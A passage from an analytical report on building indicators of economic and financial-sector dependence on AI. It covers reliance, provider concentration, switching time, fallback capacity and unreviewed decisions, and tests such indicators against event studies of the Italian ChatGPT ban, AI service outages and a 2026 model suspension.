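The calculation for 40 countries also assumes that they are separate cases. Many of them rely on the same few AI providers, so an outage that spares one will often spare the others, and 40 quiet countries may carry little more information than a handful. The bound depends on how many separate cases there really are:

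| Independent cases | Combined years without a crisis | Upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.075 |
| 40 | 160 | 0.019 |

Nobody knows the right row, but the concentration of suppliers in the British survey of financial firms suggests one of the upper ones.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. If the rate rises with dependence, the early years provide less evidence about today's rate, because less depended on AI then. Suppose the rate has doubled every year. The four years then provide only as much evidence as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 years at today's rate, and the bound on today's rate for a single case rises from 0.75 to 1.6 a year.

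Finally, the formula needs a complete count of events. An outage that stopped hospitals or payments for days would be hard to miss, but a common error could go unnoticed for years. If only half of such errors were detected, the upper bound on their rate after four years without a known case would be 1.5 a year instead of 0.75.

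## Building indicators of AI dependence

An index of AI dependence has to distinguish Alder from Birch, the two invented insurers that use AI equally but would cope very differently without it. Five measurable components are relevant to that difference. The formulas and questions below are illustrative. A service is critical, as defined in the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations.

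| Component | Formula | Question for a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | critical work that uses AI / all critical work | What share of last month's work in each critical service used AI? |
| Concentration | Σ (provider's share of AI-supported critical work)² | Which provider and which underlying model support each service? |
| Switching time | median working days to restore a service with another provider | When did you last move a critical service, and how long did it take? |
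| Fallback capacity | AI-supported critical work that could meet its deadline without the usual AI / all AI-supported critical work | What share of the work met its deadline in your last drill without the AI system? |
| Unreviewed decisions | critical decisions that AI makes without a human check / all critical decisions | How many decisions took effect last month before anyone had checked them? |

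The figures that authorities and researchers publish are only approximations of these components, and some are distant ones.

### How much critical work relies on AI

Most published figures on AI use count users. In the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of American firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. These figures come from a survey that the Bureau runs every two weeks, which makes it one of the most frequent sources on AI use.

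Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the Census survey with two other American surveys from late 2025. The results ranged from 18% to 78%:

| Who answers | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census survey) | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers (household survey) | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
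| Executives | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

These figures are compatible. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms use AI most, so a survey that counts workers gives a higher figure than one that counts firms. Allen adds that some Census respondents may still think AI use means something substantial, while an executive under pressure to look modern may be quick to say yes.

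British surveys show a similar discrepancy. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey in which 21% of financial and real-estate firms had adopted AI in early 2025. A few months earlier, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had found 75% adoption among financial firms. An index that switched from the survey with the lower figure to the one with the higher figure would show dependence more than tripling.

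None of these surveys measures reliance on AI for critical work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on extra questions in the Census survey, found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions and 66% used it only to support people's tasks. According to Allen, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

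The 2024 British survey comes closer, because it asked firms how material each use of AI was. Foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, made up 17% of all uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Financial Stability Board reports that firms rated about 12% of those uses as highly material. Highly material uses of foundation models were therefore about 2% of all AI uses, in a sector where three quarters of firms already used AI.

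Firms assign this rating themselves, and they may not know enough to get it right. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a partial understanding of it. Managers are also unaware of some AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it. The Financial Stability Board concludes that surveys alone may not be enough to assess how critical an AI service is, since that depends on how the service fits into a firm's operations and on how many other firms rely on the same provider.

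AI developers could also report how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) their customers use. Allen describes research on token use as early and focused mainly on whether demand can justify the investment in AI. Even complete token counts would measure the volume of use and not its importance, since writing a staff newsletter may use more tokens than deciding which patient to treat first.

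### A new question that looks like a boom

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began to ask about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old question, and was 17.3% under the new one. By the end of the year it was about 18%.

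Suppose an economist had applied the credit gap's method to this series, with its one-sided trend and smoothing parameter of 400,000. With so few quarters the trend is practically a straight line. If the old series rose steadily and the new one stayed at 18%, she would have seen this:

| Quarter | Measured AI use | Trend | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q3 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| 2025 Q4 | 18.0% | 13.9% | 4.1 |
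| 2026 Q1 | 18.0% | 16.4% | 1.6 |
| 2026 Q2 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0 |

The gap jumps to twice the level at which the Basel rule starts to call for extra capital, mostly because of the new question. Two quarters later the gap is gone because the trend has absorbed the jump, even though firms use as much AI as before.

The economist could try to correct the older figures by multiplying them all by 1.8, which is 18 divided by 10. But Allen found that the new wording raised measured use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The uniform correction would therefore put professional services at about 41% instead of 33%, and manufacturing at less than 9% instead of 12%. It is safer to ask the same firms both questions for several rounds before dropping the old one, so that she can estimate a correction for each industry.

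Even if the survey's question were consistent, the series would be too short to measure deviations from trend, as the credit gap does. The credit gap needs at least ten years of data, and this survey has asked about AI only since September 2023. An index of dependence should therefore use the level of each component.

### Concentration among providers and shared models

Authorities usually measure concentration by the combined share of the three largest suppliers. In the 2024 British survey, the top three made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The model share was 18% in 2022, and the 2026 survey put the three largest suppliers of access to models at 54%. The upward trend is probably real, but the sample grew from 118 firms to 196 and the questions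 changed.

A top-three share doesn't show how the market is divided among the three. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of all providers' squared shares, takes this into account. It runs from nearly 0, when there are many tiny providers, to 1, when there is only one. Suppose three providers have 54% of a market and ten small ones have 4.6% each. If the three are equal, the index is 0.12. If one of them has 50% and the other two have 2% each, it is 0.27. The top-three share is 54% in both cases, but in the second case the failure of the largest provider would stop half of the work.

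Both measures go wrong if the provider that a firm names is not the one it ultimately depends on. Suppose four software vendors each serve a quarter of a country's hospitals. The index for vendors is 0.25, but if three of them built their products on the same model and the fourth used another, the index for models is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.63. The Financial Stability Board describes five layers of supply behind a generative AI product: chips, cloud computing, training data, the model and the application. A hospital usually has a contract only for the application. Firms also differ in whether they classify a bought model that they have modified as their own or as external. The authority should therefore ask for the name of the underlying model, and it may have to get the answer from the vendors.

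The index can also be computed by country. A European bank that splits its work equally among three American companies looks diversified in an index by company but fully concentrated in an index by country. In June 2026, a US export-control directive on two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off European users, according to a Brussels Times report on a speech by ECB president Christine Lagarde.

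Firms that rely on the same models are exposed to shared errors as well as shared outages. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches over the EU's financial system, have warned that firms relying on similar models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce price movements. A low index is not always good, though. The Financial Stability Board points out that a firm with too many providers may find its systems hard to manage.

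### Time and cost to switch

Concentration would matter less if firms could move to another provider within hours. Each working day without AI leaves Birch with 700 unsettled claims, and once service returns it can settle 200 extra claims a day. If switching providers took two working days, Birch would need seven working days to clear the backlog of 1,400 claims; if it took ten, Birch would need 35 to clear 7,000.

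The Financial Stability Board recommends that authorities estimate how much it would cost to switch between AI services and how long it would take, but gives no figures. It found little evidence that any authority was assessing in depth whether firms could replace an AI service. The nearest published evidence is the British finding that only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud suppliers.

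The Board suggests proxies that an authority could collect without asking firms, such as the number of competing providers and the price and performance of the leading models. Public rankings of models provide some of this information. In July 2025, six of the 25 highest-ranked models on one leaderboard had open licences, so a firm could in principle run them on its own computers or change the company that hosts them. But a ranking shows only that a comparable model exists. To switch, Birch would still have to connect the new model to its claims database, check its decisions on old claims and perhaps get a regulator's approval. The Board expects switching to become harder as the largest suppliers sell chips, cloud services and models together, and as AI agents connect to more of a firm's other software.

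A firm's own estimate is also too optimistic if other firms have to switch at the same time. If a provider with share s of the market fails, the remaining providers have to expand by this proportion to take on all its customers:

```
extra load on the other providers  =  s / (1 − s)
```

If a provider with a 20% share failed, the others would have to handle 25% more work. If its share were 50%, they would have to handle twice as much overnight, and most customers would probably have to wait. An authority should therefore ask how long switching took in practice and increase that estimate where one provider has a large share.

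### Fallback capacity and skill without AI

The British question about exit plans and the measures that the Financial Stability Board lists for substitutability concern moving from one supplier to another, not whether staff could do the work themselves. To judge that, an authority has to know how many people are left and how well they still perform. Alder could settle 600 of its 800 AI-handled claims on time, but if its staff got one in five of them wrong, only 480 would be settled properly, and its fallback capacity would be 60% instead of 75%.

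The best evidence on whether people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible polyps live on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

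In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of how experienced doctors performed without AI after getting used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. They compared only the examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average.

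The study could not show that AI caused the fall. Zhou notes that the patients examined before and after differed in sex and use of sedation, and that it is unclear whether all the later examinations without AI were assigned at random. The researchers adjusted for the known differences but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

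A later trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, so the researchers could compare the doctors with themselves. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which Norway's quality register uses as a stand-in for adenomas:

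| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with AI and seemed to keep part of the gain, but this apparent lasting gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of these doctors performed at most 25 examinations each in the final phase.

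The six experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. But six doctors are too few to establish whether there was a moderate loss, and the lower end of the interval would still mean a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%.

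Taken together, the two studies support measuring skill directly and not assuming that it falls as AI use rises. They do not show what happens over a decade, or to doctors who have never learned to work without the tool. A simple measure would be:

```
skill retention  =  unaided success rate now / unaided success rate before AI
```

The ratio is 0.79 for the Polish doctors and 0.96 for the experienced Norwegians. Its denominator has to come from a record made before AI was introduced. If an authority compared aided with unaided work today, a difference of eight points could mean either that AI had improved the doctors' results or that the doctors had become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues raised the second possibility about earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy, though Zhou thinks it is hard to support without examining how each trial was designed.

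### Decisions that nobody reviews

The share of decisions that AI makes without review matters most for the second type of event, a common error that goes unnoticed. Financial Reporter writes that 55% of AI uses in the 2024 British survey involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. The Brussels Times reports that 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. In the 2026 British survey, only 2% of firms had given any AI agent broad autonomy.

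These surveys count uses or firms, not decisions. A bank may have 19 AI tools that draft letters for staff to approve and one that rejects card payments automatically. Then 5% of its uses are autonomous, but if the payment tool makes a million decisions a month and the others together draft 10,000 letters, AI acts alone in 99% of cases. An authority would have to ask for the number of decisions in each critical service.

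A second problem is that review can be nominal. A claims handler who approves 400 AI recommendations a day has barely a minute for each one. An authority can test the review by planting errors. Suppose Birch's staff formally check 90% of the AI system's decisions, and an auditor slips 50 wrong decisions into the ones they check. If they catch 20, they detect 40% of errors:

```
effective review  =  share checked × share of planted errors caught
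                  =  90% × 40%  =  36%
```

On paper, 10% of decisions go unreviewed, but in effect 64% do. The test takes some staff time, and the auditor has to remove the planted errors before they reach a customer. It also depends on planting errors like the AI system's own, which are hard to know in advance.

### The dependence gap

The simplest index that separates Alder from Birch is the dependence gap, the share of critical work that relies on AI and has no tested fallback. If 60% of a country's critical work relies on AI and 45% relies on AI but has a tested fallback, the gap is 15 percentage points. These numbers are invented because no authority yet collects such data.

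Both shares have to be percentages of all critical work. A survey might instead report that 45% of the AI-supported work has a fallback. The formula is then:

```
dependence gap  =  reliance × (1 − fallback capacity)
                =  60% × (1 − 45%)  =  33 points
```

The two readings of "45%" differ by a factor of more than two, so the question has to make clear which it means. For the insurers, the formula gives:

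| | Reliance | Fallback capacity | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | 75% | 20 points |
| Birch | 80% | 12.5% | 70 points |

These are also the shares of daily claims that each insurer would fail to settle on time in an outage, so the gap has a direct meaning. By contrast, a credit gap of 10 points does not measure how much anyone will lose.

The dependence gap also shows changes that a survey of adoption would miss. If reliance stays at 60% while the share with a tested fallback falls from 45% to 30% because old software has lapsed and staff have left, the gap doubles from 15 to 30 percentage points. The gap can be interpreted from the first year because it is not measured against a trend.

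A firm should count a fallback as tested only if it has run critical work on it for, say, a full working day in the past 12 months, and should count only the work that met its deadline. Otherwise firms could report fallbacks that they only hope will work. Even tested fallbacks can overlap, as with the ten insurers that all planned to hire from one staffing agency. If the insurers are the same size, and each relies on AI for 80% of its claims and could cover 60 points of that through the agency, each reports a gap of 20 points. But the agency can serve only two of them at once, so the other eight have a gap of 80 points and the average gap is 68. The authority has to ask who would provide each firm's fallback and count shared capacity only once.

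Collecting the data would not require a large new survey. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members about how they monitored AI. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none more often. Several recommended limiting surveys to a few valuable questions, and one authority credited its very high response rate to simple questions. The Board also warns that voluntary surveys attract unrepresentative firms. This would probably make this index look too favourable, because firms that rehearse their fallbacks have more reason to answer. With 105 full answers, as in the British survey of 2026, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, even if the firms are a random sample, so a rise in the gap from 15 to 20 points could be chance.

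### How weights decide rankings

An authority may want one score that also covers concentration. The choice of how to combine the components then decides which sector looks most dangerous. Suppose an authority scores three invented sectors from 0 to 1 on reliance, concentration and lack of fallback, where 1 is worst. An arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three, and a geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

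| Sector | Reliance | Concentration | Lack of fallback | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Hospitals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Payments | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With the same data, the arithmetic mean ranks payments as the most worrying sector and the other two as tied, while the geometric mean ranks hospitals first and payments last, with a score of zero.

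The arithmetic mean lets a high score on one component make up for a low one on another. That is wrong for payments, where every piece of AI-supported work has a fallback and an outage would delay nothing. The geometric mean correctly gives payments a score of zero, because a zero on any component makes the whole score zero. But it would also give zero to a sector with scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.9, in which hundreds of firms rely on hundreds of separate providers and hardly any could work without them. The firms would not all fail on the same day, but each would be as helpless as Birch if its own provider failed.

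Unequal weights cause a similar problem. If reliance gets a weight of w and the other two components share the rest equally, the arithmetic score is 0.3 + 0.6w for insurance and 0.5 for hospitals at any w. They tie in the table only because equal weighting sets w to one third. A slightly higher weight on reliance would put insurance ahead, and a slightly lower one would put hospitals ahead. The score for payments is at least as high as the score for insurance at any weight, although payments would lose nothing in an outage.

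ECB economists were able to take the weights for their composite of financial indicators from a regression on past crises. Nobody can do that for AI, so the weights remain a judgement about how outages do harm. Work goes undone only if it relies on AI and has no fallback, which is a reason to multiply reliance by lack of fallback. Concentration affects how many firms lose their AI on the same day, and should be reported separately. On these measures, insurance has a dependence gap of 27 points and a concentration score of 0.3, hospitals have 25 and 0.5, and payments have 0 and 0.9. An official can see that hospitals have nearly the same gap as insurance but higher concentration, and might reasonably worry more about them. If an authority must publish a single score, it should also publish the ranking under several sets of weights.

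### Mehta's Capability Surge Index

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an index explicitly modelled on the credit-to-GDP gap. It is part of a scheme that would require AI developers to take stronger precautions when the technology advances quickly, much as banks build up capital in a boom. These precautions include more testing, independent audits and limits on the speed of deployment. Like the credit gap, the index would be a public reference point. The authority would use it to explain its decisions but keep the final say.

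The main input is a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk. For a model m it is:

```
ECAR(m)  =  C(m) × A(m) × R(m)
```

C is the effective amount of computing used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a system that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system seen so far in the sector. R is its reach, the share of downstream systems and users it could affect if it misbehaved, relative to the most widely deployed model. A model with a C of 100 units, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4 scores 20 (100 × 0.5 × 0.4). If its developer connected it to more customers and doubled its reach to 0.8, it would score 40.

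The Capability Surge Index is the recent rate of change of this measure, summed over the most important developers. Mehta supplements it with two faster signals: models crossing danger thresholds that developers had declared in advance, and the pace of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. The change would be measured over weeks to a few quarters. Because the index is a rate of change, it needs no long-run trend and avoids the problem Quast found in the credit gap.

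The index would measure little of society's dependence on AI. The scheme covers the systems that developers use internally, for their own research and production, and leaves products for customers to a later phase. Of the three factors, only reach involves outside users, and Mehta scales it against the most widely deployed model. Suppose that within a year every developer doubles its computing, doubles the autonomy of its systems and triples their reach. The unscaled product rises by a factor of 12, but the scaled measure only doubles, because autonomy (A) and reach (R) are scored relative to a leader that has advanced by the same proportion. The tests of AI agents might pick up the increase in autonomy, but none of the inputs would pick up the increase in reach, the factor closest to dependence.

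Reach also differs from reliance. If Birch dismisses its claims staff, it becomes much more dependent, but the reach of the model it uses does not increase. A more troubling possibility is that the index falls while dependence grows. If AI systems stopped improving for two years, the index would drop to about zero and the scheme would relax its requirements, but firms could go on scrapping their old software. The index tracks how quickly developers are creating new hazards, and a country could use it for that alongside a measure of dependence.

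The index has no supporting data either. Mehta's paper contains no experiments, and the index's autonomy and reach scores would depend on reports that developers do not yet have to make. Developers would also have an interest in low scores, as banks do when they use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are. Mehta proposes a standard table for assigning scores, which any trained evaluator would apply in the same way, and would have developers publish both their own figure and the standard one.

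Mehta also lists where the comparison with banking fails. An AI system's capability doesn't appear in accounts that an auditor can check, as a bank's capital does. No market continually reprices an AI developer's risk, as investors do for a bank. Capability can jump within weeks, whereas credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to judge. And no central bank can step in with emergency lending if precautions fail. Mehta concedes that a critic could therefore see the scheme as appearing rigorous without the conditions that make it work in finance. Mehta proposes treating the measures as provisional and testing them in a pilot before anyone relies on them. The pilot would include exercises in which one team simulates an incident and another responds.

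## Testing on outages, bans and withdrawn services

AI services fail fairly often, and governments have sometimes forced a provider to withdraw one. None of these events has been a crisis, but an authority can use them to check whether the firms with the highest dependence scores lost the most when the service stopped. Economists call this kind of test an event study, which measures what changed around a sudden event and compares the affected people or firms with similar unaffected ones.

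### How to run the test

1. Before any event, record each firm's dependence gap and the provider and model it uses. Do not change the record later.
2. After an event, measure each firm's loss, such as late work, errors and overtime, and the time it took to clear the backlog.
3. Measure the same things at similar firms that kept access, for instance because they use another provider.
4. Check whether firms with higher scores lost more, after allowing for the difference between high and low scorers at the comparison firms.
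5. Repeat the calculation for a date on which nothing failed. This is a placebo test, and it should find no effect.

Indicator scores need to be collected before the outage. After a damaging outage, a manager knows that the fallback was poor and will say so in a survey, so a score collected then would match the damage whether or not the indicator can predict it.

The comparison firms matter because dependent firms may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose some insurers' AI provider fails for a week while other insurers' provider keeps working. The invented figures are the shares of claims that they settle late:

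| Dependence gap | Provider failed | Provider kept working | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46% | 16% | 30 points |
| Low | 14% | 4% | 10 points |

Among insurers that lost their AI, the share of claims settled late was 32 percentage points higher for high scorers than for low scorers. Among insurers whose AI kept working, the gap was 12 points, perhaps because high scorers are short of staff in general. That leaves 20 points attributable to the outage.

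### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The next day OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian internet addresses. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training. The ban suits an event study because the regulator acted for privacy reasons unrelated to productivity and gave firms no warning.

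Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the share prices of 228 Italian firms with those of 228 similar firms elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They classed firms as exposed if they were in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT can do many tasks. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, exposed firms did 4.7 percentage points better than the rest in the other countries but about 4 points worse in Italy, so the estimated effect is −8.7 points. As a placebo test, they made the same comparison for August 2022, when Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. Exposed firms did not fall behind then, which suggests that they were not simply more sensitive to bad news about Italy.

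An 8.7% fall is far too large to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. If investors value a firm at 15 years' profits, a month without profit would reduce its value by about 0.6%. Most of the fall must therefore reflect expectations about later years, such as stricter regulation of AI in Italy. Consistent with this, the exposed firms' share prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The market as a whole did not move significantly either. The classification by industry also measures how useful ChatGPT could be to a firm, which is weak evidence of whether the firm could manage without it.

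The evidence from financial analysts is closer to a test of dependence. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 177 analysts, about a third of them working in Italy, who forecast the earnings of 112 Italian firms. During the ban, analysts in Italy lost access to ChatGPT, while analysts abroad who covered the same firms kept it. The likelihood that an analyst in Italy issued a forecast for a firm in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to analysts abroad.

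The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds something like a score recorded beforehand, by running software that detects AI-written text on reports from before the ban. The analysts whose reports looked most like AI writing cut back their forecasts the most, and forecasts also became less accurate. High scorers lost more than low scorers, as they should if the score is a good indicator. However, the score measures only reliance, so it would not distinguish an analyst who had forgotten how to work without AI from one who was merely slower without it. Detection software also misclassifies some texts.

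### Three answers from the same ban

Other researchers studied the ban using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and which records every change they make. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released while the ban was still in force, found that Italian programmers' output fell by half for two working days and then recovered. Its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), used a larger sample and found no overall fall. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found a moderate fall.

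| Study | Users | Period | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | over 8,000 professionals | days around the ban | about −50% for two working days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | over 36,000 | four working days before and four after | no significant overall effect |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after | −6.4% |

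Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, because programmers design, write, test and revise software over weeks. That may well explain part of the difference, but not why the first version found such a large fall over an equally short period. The large fall more likely comes from the choice of users and of the measure of output.

The two later studies also disagree about who was harmed. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. They suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing novices down. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' output fell most. An indicator that gave novices the highest scores would therefore pass a test against Bonabi and colleagues' study and fail one against Kreitmeir and Raschky's. To avoid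 choosing the flattering result, an authority should publish, before it sees any data, how it will measure loss and over how long a period.

The ban also left people with ways to keep using AI. Two rival chatbots, Claude and Bard, were still available, and so was GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Google searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and in the use of Tor, a network with a similar purpose. The studies therefore estimate the effect of losing one product when others were easily available. Bonabi and colleagues checked for switching and VPN use and concluded that neither changed their results much.

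### Outages of large AI services

Outages provide many more events than bans do. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of failures at AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu merged duplicates among 5,291 status reports for 17 developers of large AI models, which left 3,085 incidents. Of these, 709 affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. None of the 709 would count as an event under a rule that requires 48 hours without service, so they are only proxies for the longer loss of service that an authority fears.

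Wu used the register to study people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The programs make money from small price differences, for example, and their operators have to keep releasing new versions. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators who released new trading software fell to about 67% of its normal level. It was 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as usual. Releases of software unrelated to trading, which served as a kind of placebo, did not change either.

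An operator can depend on AI to write its software but not to run it, and a single score for the whole business would hide that difference. The blockchain does not show which operators used AI or which provider they paid, so Wu could not check whether the heaviest AI users lost the most.

Investors also seem to trade less without AI. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the researchers' university in Singapore. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute periods and found that small investors traded 5.6% less during outages. A placebo test showed no such effect. *Generative AI and Asset Management* is closer to the procedure above because it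 scores hedge funds on their reliance on generative AI. It found that adopters earned returns 3–5% a year higher, and used ChatGPT outages to check whether the tool was responsible.

Heavy users of AI can lose little when it becomes unavailable. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it. A survey of AI use would have put them among the most dependent workers.

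All these studies count code, trades or forecasts. None measures the loss that the dependence gap should predict, which is late work in a critical service such as hospital care or payments.

### The suspension of June 2026

The US export-control directive of June 2026 came closer to the event that worries European authorities, but nobody appears to have measured how it affected users. The American developer Anthropic released two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models running. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the company could not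 quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), access returned on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on Anthropic's own platforms, including its programming tool. The Brussels Times reported that Christine Lagarde said in her speech of 30 September that the second model was still available only to organisations vetted by the US administration.

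In its statement, Anthropic apologises for the disruption but does not estimate its extent, and Lagarde gave no figure for Europe's losses. In a policy article, Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and governments in allied countries that lost access without warning or contractual remedy, but they do not measure the damage. They think the danger to national security lies mostly in the future, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic security failings. The episode shows that a government can cut off a model within hours, so a sudden loss of service is more than a hypothetical trigger.

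Even a careful study would probably have found only small losses. The models had been out for just three days, so hardly any firm can have abandoned its old way of working for them. Customers could move to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor, so they lost only the difference between the newest model and the next best. American customers lost the models too, which rules out a comparison between Europe and the United States. An authority could at least have asked firms how long they took to switch models, which firms rarely know from experience.

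### Twenty firms and one outage

Suppose an authority has recorded the dependence gaps of 20 insurers, all customers of one AI provider, and the provider fails for three days. Five insurers settle more than a quarter of their claims late, which the authority had defined as serious disruption. To test the indicator, it pairs each of these five with each of the 15 others, which makes 75 pairs. A pair counts as correct if the disrupted insurer had the larger gap before the outage.

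| Disrupted insurer | Gap before the outage | Other insurers with a lower gap (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 points | 15 |
| 2 | 66 points | 15 |
| 3 | 52 points | 13 |
| 4 | 41 points | 10 |
| 5 | 23 points | 7 |
| Total | | 60 |

Of the 75 pairs, 60 are correct, so the AUC is 0.80, where 0.5 would be chance. By the standards of the credit-to-GDP gap that looks good. But it rests on five disrupted firms, and a standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil shows how uncertain it is:

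```
A   =  60 / 75          =  0.80
Q1  =  A / (2 − A)      =  0.667
Q2  =  2A² / (1 + A)    =  0.711

variance  =  [ A(1 − A) + (5 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (15 − 1)(Q2 − A²) ] / 75
          =  [ 0.160 + 0.107 + 0.996 ] / 75  =  0.0168

standard error  =  √0.0168  =  0.13
```

Q1 is the chance that two randomly chosen disrupted insurers both have a higher gap than one randomly chosen other insurer. Q2 is the chance that one disrupted insurer has a higher gap than two others. The formula includes them because the 75 pairs are not independent. The insurer with a gap of 23 points appears in 15 of them, and if its gap had been 5 points, below all the others, the AUC would have been 0.71.

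The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 0.55 to 1.05. An AUC cannot exceed 1, and the upper end does so because the approximation is rough for so few firms. The indicator may be excellent or hardly better than chance. With 200 insurers, 50 of them disrupted, the same AUC would have a standard error of 0.04 and an interval from 0.72 to 0.88.

### One failure is one event

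The authority would have learned less than the narrower interval suggests, because all 200 insurers went through the same outage. Suppose the provider had failed on a Saturday night. Hospitals work through the weekend and would have suffered, while most insurers would hardly have noticed. An indicator that gives hospitals higher scores than insurers would then look excellent, but the same indicator could look poor after a failure on a Monday morning, which could hit insurers hardest. Including more firms would give a more precise answer about that Saturday, but not about the next outage. Comparing firms only within their own sector removes this problem, but every firm would still share other features of the outage, such as its length and cause.

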